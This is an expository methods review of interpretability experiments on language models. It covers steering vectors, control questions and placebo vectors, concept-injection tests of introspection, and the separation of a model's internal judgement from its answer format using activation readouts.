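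To find the effect at that value, they measure each vector at six strengths and interpolate between the two nearest. They interpolate in √K because K grows roughly as the square of the strength. Suppose a vector changes the answer margin by 0.2 when K is 0.0009 and by 0.5 when K is 0.0036. The square roots of these K values are 0.03 and 0.06. At K = 0.0016, where the square root is 0.04, the estimated effect is 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.01/0.03) = 0.3.

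This comparison showed that a direction that detects a concept very well can be poor at changing it. Near the best setting for detection, a direction ranked a random true answer above a random false one at least 96% of the time. When side effects were equal, it moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. If steering with the best detector has no effect, the concept may still play a part in the answer.

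In the "I don't know" experiment, comparing steering with a random vector that had equal side effects also prevented the mistaken conclusion that steering helped the models recall facts. For 33 to 71 questions per model, the main answer was wrong but one of five samples was right. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers in the three models, while the random vector corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker attribute the corrections to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few questions.

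The code that applies the intervention should also be run at strength zero to check that its output is identical to the untouched model's. This check takes little time and detects code that alters the text when it should do nothing. Assefa and Cho found this error in their early code when they repeated their test on Gemma 3 1B, and they discarded the affected runs.

With the corrected code, their vector changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random vector. In 27 of the 28, the answer moved in the expected direction. But their vector changed the wording in 83 runs and the random one in 39, so most changes in wording left the choice of document the same. Their significance test also treats the 960 runs as independent, although they come from 240 questions. Resampling the questions would give a more accurate confidence interval, though the difference is so large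 that the conclusion would probably hold.

### Subtracting the change on control questions

A placebo vector tests whether any disturbance would produce the effect. It doesn't show whether the real vector also changes answers to unrelated questions, for example by making "yes" more likely everywhere. For that, the experimenter needs control questions in the same format, with the same answer words. The control-adjusted effect is

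average change on target questions − average change on control questions

Under the additive account of a yes/no answer, a threshold shift adds the same amount to both averages, so subtracting one from the other removes it. If steering raises the log-odds of "yes" by 3 on questions about lying and by 1 on questions about geography, the adjusted effect is 2.

Lu and colleagues used neutral words as controls. The model had to choose between two words in a prompt that gave no reason to prefer either. In 80 pairs, one word was positive and the other negative, such as "correct" and "incorrect". The other 20 pairs were neutral, such as "apple" and "banana". The slope of the logit difference was 0.795 for the positive–negative pairs and 0.03 (interval −0.017 to 0.080) for the neutral pairs. The interval shows that any average effect on the neutral pairs was at most about a tenth of the effect on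 the positive–negative pairs, which is more informative than reporting only that the neutral slope was not significant.

But an average near zero is easier to get with neutral pairs, because the order of subtraction is arbitrary. "Correct" is clearly the positive word in its pair, but the experimenter could subtract the logit of "banana" from that of "apple" or the other way round. Large positive and negative slopes could then cancel out, so the experimenter should also report how much the slopes vary between control pairs.

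The number of controls affects precision as much as the number of targets does. If the changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups, 80 targets and 20 controls give the adjusted effect a standard error of 0.375. With 50 of each, it falls to 0.3. To calculate a confidence interval from data, the experimenter resamples the targets and controls separately and, in each draw, subtracts the controls' average change from the targets'.

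Subtraction gives the wrong answer when the targets and controls start in different places and the intervention isn't a simple shift on the chosen scale:

| Intervention | Change on targets | Change on controls | Adjusted effect | True specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to all log-odds, and 2 more on targets | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Adds 3 to all log-odds, but the experimenter measures probability (targets start at 50%, controls at 98.2%) | 45.3 points | 1.7 points | 43.6 points | None |
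| Doubles all log-odds (targets start at 1, controls at −4) | 1 | −4 | 5 | None |

The design in the second row is common because experimenters like control questions with obvious answers. But saturation can hide even a large shift in these answers, so the controls can look unaffected when they aren't. Using log-odds solves this problem but not the one in the third row, where the intervention multiplies the log-odds.

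The best protection is to choose controls whose starting log-odds cover the same range as those of the targets. This means including questions that the model firmly answers "yes", questions that it firmly answers "no", and questions on which it is undecided. The experimenter can then fit a line to the controls in the same before-and-after plot and use it to predict where each target would have ended up without a specific effect. In the third row, the line would have a slope of 2 and predict that a target starting at 1 moves to 2. The target did move to 2, so the estimated specific effect is zero.

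## A worked case: asking a model whether a concept was injected

Concept injection means steering a model with the vector for a concept, such as bread. Researchers then ask the model whether a concept was injected, to test for introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. This is a good case for comparing answer formats because the experimenter knows whether and where the injection took place, so every answer is either right or wrong. Researchers have also asked the question in several formats, with different results.

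### Lindsey's experiment and its control

Lindsey (2026) ran the experiment on nine released Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word, he recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activations, starting just before that question and continuing to the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed a detection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one.

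Injecting a vector might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check, Lindsey injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and the share of "yes" answers did not rise. But this control can miss a general shift towards "yes" because it only counts answers. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" start at −4 on the detection question and −12 on a factual question. A uniform shift of 5 raises them to 1 and −7, so the model now usually claims to detect a thought but still gets the factual question right. The control rules out a general shift only if the two kinds of question start from similar log-odds, which readers can't check because Lindsey reports only the answers.

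Naming the right concept seems to be stronger evidence than answering "yes", since a pull towards "yes" doesn't favour any particular concept, but steering could also produce the name without any detection. The vector makes the concept's name more likely, and *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post on open models, points out that a reply beginning "Yes, I detect an injected thought" is likely to continue with the injected concept.

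Lindsey tested one version of this worry, that injecting "bread" might make a model claim a detection only because the claim lets it mention bread. He changed the prompt so that the model could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. Random vectors produced claims of detection less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even when their length was four times the usual injection strength.

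### Yes/no detection in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into a single sentence of the prompt and asked Llama 3.1 8B, "Did you detect an injected thought at SENTENCE 1?" They measured the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO" for injections at eight layers and five strengths. They then subtracted the baseline difference of −3.96, which favoured "NO", and scored the change. With the strongest injection at layer 0, detection accuracy was 97.3%, where chance is 50%.

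At that setting, however, "NO" was still about twice as likely as "YES", so the model usually did not report noticing anything. The average change was +3.19, which raised the logit difference from −3.96 to −0.77.

Hahami and colleagues then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The table shows how far each injection moved the logit difference towards "YES":

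| Injection | Detection question | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, strongest injection | +3.19 | +3.22 |
| Layer 0, average of five strengths | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| Layer 4, average | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| Layer 8, average | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Layer 16, average | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Layer 24, average | −0.42 | −0.41 |

The control-adjusted effect is therefore close to zero at every layer. The injection made "YES" more likely for both kinds of question in the early layers and slightly less likely from layer 8 onwards. *Introspection or confusion?*, another forum post, describes a similar match between introspection and control questions in Mistral 22B and smaller models. The match in Llama is closer than one would expect from such different questions, so the test would be worth repeating with more control questions. But these data give no evidence that the yes/no answers reflect detection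 of the injected concept.

### Two readings of the same correlation

Across the 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. Detection minus control averaged −0.01, with a spread of 0.03, which rules out a large specific effect. The correlation alone could not rule this out, because it would also have been perfect if the detection question had always moved three times as far as the controls.

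Three of the same researchers present the result again in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, where the main text and an appendix draw opposite conclusions from it:

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each question | Log-odds of "Yes" with the injection, minus log-odds without it | Log-odds of "Yes", with no baseline mentioned |
| Settings | 40 combinations of layer and strength | 12 combinations |
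| Correlation of detection and control | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| What averages −0.006 ± 0.033 | The net signal, apparently detection minus control | The control question alone |
| Conclusion | A general shift towards "yes" explains the result | The "yes" answers reflect genuine detection |

The appendix's reading does not hold, because log-odds of −0.006 on its control question, "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", would mean that the model was evenly split. A change from a baseline that the appendix leaves out could explain a mean near zero, but not a spread of 0.033. In the earlier study, the control shifts average close to zero because rises in the early layers offset falls in the later ones, but their range is far too wide, from +1.66 to about −0.42 even after averaging over strengths. The figure does match the difference between detection and control in that study.

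The correlation also can't support detection in the way the appendix suggests. If the model answered "yes" because it had detected the injection, its answers to the detection question should change while its answers to the control question stay the same. Instead, the two change almost exactly together, which is evidence for a shared cause.

### Finding the injected sentence

Hahami and colleagues also asked Llama where the injection was. They showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one, and started the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE". They then compared the logits of the numbers 1 to 10. They ran each set of sentences ten times, injecting into a different sentence each time.

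A simple account of the logit of number j, when the injection is in sentence i, is

ℓⱼ = bⱼ + c + s·[i = j]

Here bⱼ is the model's preference for number j or for the sentence beside it, c is a shift that affects every number equally, and s is extra support for the injected sentence. The bracket equals 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The shift c can't change which number has the highest logit. If s is zero, the model picks the same number in all ten runs and is right once, so its accuracy is 10% however strong its preferences are. A general pull towards "YES" doesn't raise accuracy either, because "YES" is not one of the answers.

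Accuracy reached 88% for injections at layer 2, 76% at layer 3 and 65% at layer 4. It fell to chance or below for injections from layer 11 onwards. The second task was to pick which of two sentences had the stronger injection, and the researchers ran each pair again with the strengths swapped. Llama was right 83% of the time at layer 3 when the strengths were 7 and 3. Accuracy averaged 47% for injections at layers 15 to 30, about what guessing would give.

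These are the best results from a large grid of layers and strengths. Chance can't explain 88%, but it isn't typical. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* reports an average of 16.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama across all settings tested, and 44.1% on the comparison of strengths.

The same caution applies to the paper's training results. The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to find the injected sentence, which raised its average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also report that the training carried over to the strength comparison, where one version raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 52.2%. But guessing gives 50% on that task, so the average rose only from below chance to about chance. Accuracy at the best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, which is better evidence of transfer.

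### What else could explain a correct choice

The forced-choice results show that information about the injection's location affects the model's answer, but not that the model recognises the injection as a change to its own internal state.

The injected sentence may attract the answer to any question about the sentences. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in the next layer (the components that draw information from earlier tokens) increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The model might choose that sentence even if asked which one came from a newspaper. The researchers controlled for position and content but did not ask an unrelated question like this. The forced-choice format therefore needs control questions too, even though it removes the pull towards "yes".

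The model may also notice that something is unusual without recognising that the cause is internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to the input text. They take this as a sign of generic anomaly detection. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. In their view, a test of introspection must require the model to use information that isn't available from the input and to represent its own state as such.

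Finally, the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought" leaves the model no way to answer that nothing happened. A model that would never report an injection unprompted could still score 88%. So the forced-choice result doesn't contradict the yes/no result. The injection affects which sentence number the model favours, but it doesn't make "YES" more likely on the detection question than on any other question.

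### Percentages and logits in Qwen 32B

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, obtained a different yes/no result with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about an injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the only trace was in the KV cache, which stores results from earlier tokens for the model to use when it processes later ones.

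With a plain description of the procedure, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the rise was from 0.8% to 39.9%. Four groups of control questions moved less:

- Factual questions with the answer "no" and factual questions with the answer "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points.
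- Open questions, such as "Does pineapple belong on pizza?", moved by at most 8.0 points.
- Questions that often mislead the model, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", moved by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, they moved more than the detection question did.

The result for the factual questions is weak evidence, because saturation could hide a large shift. The table converts the probabilities to log-odds. The conversion is approximate for the measured rows, which are averages over concepts and vectors:

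| Question | P("yes") before and after | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, with the document | 0.8% to 39.9% | 39.1 | 4.4 |
| Detection, without it | 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Invented factual control | 0.01% to 0.2% | 0.19 | 3.0 |
| Invented factual control, firmer "no" | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Open control, starting at 50% | 50% to 58% | 8 | 0.3 |

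A factual control could therefore shift more in logits than the detection question and still change by less than the reported 0.2 percentage points. An appendix plots the logit shifts of "yes" and "no", but the text gives no values for them, and the argument that the effect is specific relies on percentages.

The open questions are more informative. They start at about 50% on average, and a uniform shift of 4.4 in log-odds would take a question from 50% to about 99%. Even if three of the questions started at 1% and three at 99%, that shift would raise the average by about 23 points, well above the 8 that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues observed. The misleading questions also moved by less than 4.4. If they started anywhere between 10% and 50%, their rise of 25.8 points is a log-odds shift of about 1.1 to 1.6. A uniform "yes" shift is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 39.1 points, although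 the logits for each question would show this for certain.

Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors allow a fairer comparison in percentages, because the question and the starting P("yes") are the same. Averaged over 16 prompts, random vectors raised P("yes") by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. It is therefore unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would produce the larger increase.

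The answers still depended heavily on the prompt. With the document, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy with and without an injection) was 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly and 84% when it wrongly described the researcher's intervention as fine-tuning the weights. A "yes" therefore doesn't show that the model recognised what the researchers had done to it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document raised false positives to 97% and lowered balanced accuracy to 37.9%. These figures imply that the model said "yes" in about 73% of injection trials, which would look like good detection to anyone who didn't check the trials without an injection.

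### Identifying the concept

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had Qwen choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, with a further option for no injection. They measured the result as mutual information, which is the amount that the model's choice reveals about the true concept:

I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers inject concept i and the model chooses concept j. The result is 0 bits if the choice is unrelated to the injection, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the model is always right. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, which is like narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about three. The prompt that produced the rise to 39.9% gave 1.05 bits.

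This measure corrects for the model's bias towards certain answers. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" in 99.7% of the trials in which it was the injected concept, but it also chose "programming" 43% of the time overall. It identified "love" in only 38.9% of the trials in which that was the injected concept, but this was eight times as often as it chose "love" overall.

A shift toward "yes" can't produce such a pattern. A simple urge to say the concept's name can't either, because the answer is a digit and the researchers shuffled the list. But the injected concept may persist in the cache and make one item on the list look more relevant. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise this objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that they can't rule that explanation out. Another limitation is that the 1.66 bits come from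 layer 62 of 64, and the information was lower at the output. The researchers read that layer with the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into token probabilities as if it were the last layer.

The prompts with the best identification, as measured by mutual information, were ones on which yes/no detection was at chance. Across the 24 prompts, mutual information and sensitivity to injection correlated at 0.68 in Qwen 32B, but there was no significant correlation in the two larger models tested.

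### Closer controls in larger models

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Without steering, neither model claimed to detect an injected concept. With steering, Qwen claimed to detect one in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer.

They also used the logit lens to check their factual controls. In the middle layers, steering raised the ratio of P("yes") to P("no") on the detection question, even in trials where the model went on to answer "no". On the control questions, it mostly lowered that ratio or left it unchanged. This is the opposite of what a general shift toward "yes" would produce, and the saturation objection applies less to ratios. The size of the rise is uncertain because the main text gives factors of 10 to 1,000 and an appendix gives factors of a million or more. The readings also come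 from inside the network, not from its final output.

Their most useful addition is a set of control questions that resemble the detection question. In these, a researcher tells the model that some strange experience or event will occur on half of the trials. Qwen's answers under steering show how much the choice of control matters:

| Question | Share of "yes" | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 53.9% | Layer 30, average of five strengths |
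| Do you have hands you can feel? | 29% | Layer 30, strongest |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% | Layer 30, strongest |
| Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | 0.4% | All layers and strengths |

Steering seems to make the model more willing to accept strange claims in this kind of prompt, and plain factual questions reveal almost none of this effect. The detection rate was still higher than the rate of "yes" answers to the closer controls at the layers where Lederman and Mahowald compared them. At many other layers, the steered model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, although it had no evidence about the other model.

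An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. The researchers dropped that interpretation after finding that the prompt about another model was also much longer. When they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, it also reported few injections at the early layers. A shorter prompt about another model produced far more "yes" answers, though often still fewer than the question about the model itself.

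Their main conclusion is that models can detect that something happened without knowing what. When Qwen claimed a detection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Stopping the steering before the reply began barely changed the detection rate but sharply reduced mentions of the right concept at the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the reply than wrong ones. These results suggest that much of the correct naming in Lindsey's format comes from continued steering.

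A low detection rate may partly reflect a strict threshold for reporting an injection. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise it, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the directions associated with refusal from the activations of Gemma 3 27B. Detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. In signal detection terms, the later rates give a d′ of about 1.8. At the same d′, a detection rate of 10.8% implies a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which could easily appear as 0% in a small sample. A lower threshold could therefore explain the whole rise in detection, even if the model distinguishes injections from ordinary trials no better than before.

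### A test that would separate the explanations

Hahami and colleagues' ten-sentence task could distinguish the remaining explanations with two additions. One is an unrelated question with no right answer, such as which sentence came from a newspaper, so that the model has no firm answer for saturation to protect. The other is a set of trials in which one sentence is odd in the text itself, perhaps because of a strange word, and there is no injection. The explanations predict different choices:

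| Explanation | Injection, asked about the injection | Injection, asked about the newspaper | Odd text, asked about an injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disturbed sentence attracts any answer | Injected sentence | Injected sentence | Odd sentence |
| The model detects anything unusual | Injected sentence | No preference for it | Odd sentence |
| The model detects changes to its activations | Injected sentence | No preference for it | No preference for it |

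The odd text and the injection would need to disturb the activations about equally, since a weak oddity might go unnoticed under any of the three explanations. Adding "none of them" as an eleventh option, along with trials that have neither an injection nor an odd sentence, would show whether the model can also tell when nothing is there. That option brings back a threshold, so the experimenter should analyse it separately from the choice among the ten sentences.

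## Separating a changed judgement from a changed way of answering

When a model's answer changes with the format, its outputs alone often can't show whether it assessed the item differently or gave a different answer based on the same assessment. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the assessment before the model turns it into an answer.

### Choosing an answer and finding its letter

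Work on multiple-choice questions suggests that models choose an option and produce its letter in two separate steps. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), a study of the language model Chinchilla, identified "correct letter heads", attention heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the chosen option's letter and copy it to the output. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes other heads that attend mainly to the text of the options. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of analysing models' internals, reports generally strong evidence that models first compute the position of the right option and then look up the letter there.

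Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined when Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-8B select an option and when they attach its letter. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations) to predict the winning option in school science questions, then shuffled the letters while leaving the option texts in place. Just after the last option, the middle layers encoded the winning option but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, close to the point where the model answers.

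A signal that a probe can read may still have no influence on the answer. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that their probe used with the same part from another run. This hardly changed the answer when they did it just after the options, but changed it strongly at the last token before the answer. The model may use the early information in a form that the probe doesn't capture.

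In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division when models rate or classify texts. In five models, they found components that affected both a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No". They then copied the activations of these shared components from a prompt that deserved a high rating into a classification prompt that deserved a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this flipped at least 99% of the labels on four of five tasks. In Gemma 3 27B, it flipped 97% on one task and less than 6% on each of the others. They attribute the failures to the later, format-specific components but acknowledge that the shared activations might also depend on the format.

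A model can give apparently inconsistent answers without changing its judgement. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The same judgement could produce both answers if the model only counts descriptions as similar when their rating is above 3.

### Reading a judgement from the activations

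Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tried to measure a model's judgement (its internal assessment) separately from its verdict (the answer it gives). In their main experiments, a model answers a question from a test of maths, science or general knowledge. It is then given the question and its own answer, and must classify the answer as correct or incorrect. The instruction changes while the question and answer stay the same.

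The method has five steps:

1. Record the hidden state, which is the vector of activations in the final layer just before the verdict.
2. Using the ordinary question "Is the proposed answer correct? Answer Yes or No", subtract the average state for wrong answers from the average state for right ones. The result, w, is the readout direction. The score of a new input with hidden state h is w·h.
3. Record the same input under two instructions, a and b, and take the difference h⁽ᵃ⁾ − h⁽ᵇ⁾. The pairs come from five answer formats, and from ordinary and negated questions in two other tasks: whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a response is safe.
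4. Subtract the average difference from each set of pairs, and find the few directions along which the remaining differences vary most. The researchers keep the directions that come out nearly the same in two halves of the data, typically eight. These form the expression subspace, E.
5. Remove the part of w that lies in E, which leaves (I − EEᵀ)w. The score along this direction is the isolated judgement.

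Steps 3 and 4 don't use the benchmark's labels of right and wrong, but step 2 does.

A constructed example in which the hidden state has only two numbers shows why this could work. The first number is the judgement, and the second is the tendency to say "Yes", which reverses when the question becomes "Is the proposed answer incorrect?"

| | Ordinary question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| State for a right answer | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
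| State for a wrong answer | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Readout (sum of both numbers) | 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Isolated judgement (first number only) | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

The readout works on the ordinary question but fails on the negated one because it adds the judgement to a tendency that has changed sign. For each input, the states under the two questions differ only in this tendency, so the differences between them show what to remove.

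The researchers measure success by AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC in the grammar tests, applied here to right and wrong answers. A value of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means right answers tend to score lower. An instruction that only shifts all scores by the same amount can't lower the AUROC.

### What changes with the instruction

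The correctness results are averages over 14 combinations of model and test, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, the last column shows a readout fitted directly to that row's instruction.

| Task and instruction | Verdict | Readout | Isolated judgement | Readout fitted to this instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ordinary question | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
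| Correctness, negated question | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Correctness, "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Entailment, negated question | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Safety, negated question | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The researchers estimated the subspace for that task without any of the instructions below the first row, so the recovery doesn't come from fitting to the same prompts. Changing only the answer symbols had little effect on the original readout. When the model answered with letters or a full sentence, that readout stayed within 0.009, on average, of one fitted to the new format.

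The verdict and the readout often failed in different models. On the general knowledge test TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B handled the negated question well, with a verdict AUROC of 0.853, but its readout fell to 0.174. We would expect this if the readout partly measures whether the next word will be "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict fell to 0.432 while the readout stayed at 0.684. The isolated judgement was about 0.83 in both models.

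A polarity flip would mislead an experimenter who tested a model like Qwen2.5-7B. If a model ignores the negation entirely, its log-odds of "Yes" are the same for the original and negated questions, so half their difference is zero however strong its judgement. The experimenter can check for this by asking both versions about items with obvious answers.

The damage to the readout appears in the later layers:

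| Depth in the network | Readout, ordinary question | Readout, negated question | Isolated judgement, negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
| 90% | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

When the prompt specified the format before the question, a linear classifier could identify the instruction with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model began to answer, so a lack of information about the format doesn't explain the delay. An experimenter can therefore avoid most of the disruption by reading activations halfway through the network, but loses about 0.03 of AUROC on the ordinary question.

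### Controls for the expression subspace

Jang and colleagues tested whether removing other directions would work as well. The results below are medians for the negated correctness question, where the unaltered readout scored 0.694 and the isolated judgement scored 0.805.

- Erasing the information about which instruction the model had received, by two standard methods, gave 0.695 and 0.689. Such erasure mostly targets average differences between instructions, which don't affect a ranking.
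- Removing the directions in which the hidden states varied most lowered the AUROC by 0.087. Removing random directions had no effect.
- Estimating the subspace only from pairs in which both verdicts expressed the same judgement gave 0.784. The method therefore doesn't depend on cases where the model changed its mind.

The subspace also carried over to a new family of instructions, where the isolated judgement averaged 0.792.

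The choice of pairs matters more. The average for the negated question rose from 0.650 to 0.733 with only the five answer formats, and to 0.801 with only the negation pairs from the other two tasks. Anyone using the method therefore needs examples in which the meaning of the answer reverses, not just examples with different letters and words. A simpler alternative, a readout fitted to labelled examples in which A meant correct and others in which B did, came close at 0.794.

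### One vector under three formats

To find out whether the readout direction affects the verdict, the researchers used it as a steering vector. They fitted it to yes/no questions at 75% of the network's depth and added it there at seven strengths from −1 to 1, where one unit is a standard deviation of the states along that direction. They measured the logit of the answer that means "correct" minus the logit of the other answer:

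| Format | Change in logit difference per unit | Combinations with a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 2.39 | 14 of 14 |
| A means correct | 1.30 | 14 of 14 |
| B means correct | 0.46 | 13 of 14 |

Between the two extreme strengths, the yes/no logit difference changed by about 4.8, but the share of "correct" verdicts rose by only 9.3 percentage points. The placebo vectors, whether random or fitted to shuffled labels, changed the logit difference by at most 0.005 per unit.

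The same vector had nearly three times as much effect when A meant correct as when B did. Suppose that it adds m to the answer that means "correct" and a to the letter A:

A means correct: m + a = 1.30

B means correct: m − a = 0.46

Half the sum gives m = 0.88, the part that follows the meaning, and half the difference gives a = 0.42, a pull towards the letter A. The researchers do not report these two numbers, which are calculated here from the published slopes. The calculation assumes that the effects add and that each is equally strong under both mappings. If the models follow the instruction less well when B means correct, the meaning effect would be weaker under that mapping, and the slopes could differ without any pull towards A. Steering with other pairs of labels, or on unrelated A/B questions, would help distinguish these explanations.

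Even the 0.88 may not be entirely a change of judgement. Both letter formats asked whether the answer is correct, so the reply meaning "correct" was also the affirmative one. A stronger verdict attachment or a lower threshold for calling anything correct would also raise m. The experimenter could test for a stronger attachment by steering under the negated question, and for a lower threshold by comparing the shifts for right and wrong answers, which the published slopes average together.

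The split also depends on the layer. At half depth, the slopes were 0.61 and 0.49, which gives a meaning effect of 0.55 and a pull towards A of only 0.06. At 90% of depth, the slope was −0.16 when B meant correct, so on the same assumptions the pull towards A was stronger than the effect of meaning. Steering at half depth had a smaller effect, but a larger share of it depended on what the letters meant.

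### Vectors that mostly follow the letter

The letter can matter much more when the experimenter fits the vector to lettered answers. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used descriptions of behaviour that is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They fitted vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. The table shows the effect on the original letters and on the original meanings, after subtracting the effect of random vectors:

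| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the original meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as fitted) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

If the two effects add, averaging the last column over all six rows cancels the effect of the letters and leaves the effect of the meaning, about 1.0. The other column averages about 3.6, which is the effect of the letters. The sum of 4.6 is close to the 4.63 measured in the original format, so the additive assumption works well here. By this arithmetic, less than a quarter of the original effect followed the meaning.

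Gao and colleagues also found that the letter effect appeared mainly in later layers. It almost vanished when they fitted the vector to activations from the end of the scenario, before the prompt listed the options. In tests that also varied the order of the options and the type of label, however, Qwen2.5-7B's answers followed the options' meaning more than their labels. The same was true of the models as a group on a second set of social judgements, but the researchers steered middle layers in that test, so the layer, the material or both may explain the difference.

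In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) reached a similar result with vectors for simple language tasks. When they reassigned the output labels, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not reverse.

A steering vector can change a model's answers without changing its judgement, and one cause is the choice of examples used to fit the vector. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models for which almost all successes on contradictory statements were "contradiction" answers, and failures were "entailment" answers. Subtracting failures from successes then gives a vector for the label, even if the experimenter meant to capture something else. Balancing the labels within both groups avoids this.

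Balancing the answer letters doesn't prevent every confusion. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma 3 4B instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable. Averaged over items on which the model is usually right, such a vector would appear to improve its judgement. The test items should therefore include some on which the model initially prefers the wrong answer.

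### Objections to the isolated judgement

Jang and colleagues steered with the whole readout direction, and about half of its squared length lies in the expression subspace. They leave it to future work to steer the judgement and its expression separately, so they haven't yet shown that the isolated judgement affects the verdict.

An experiment by Shih and colleagues suggests what such evidence would look like. They trained a model to track a changing state through a series of moves, then altered its internal record of the state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for control edits. The equivalent test for a judgement would be to raise the isolated signal and check that the model becomes more likely to output "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, and "No"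 when asked whether it is incorrect.

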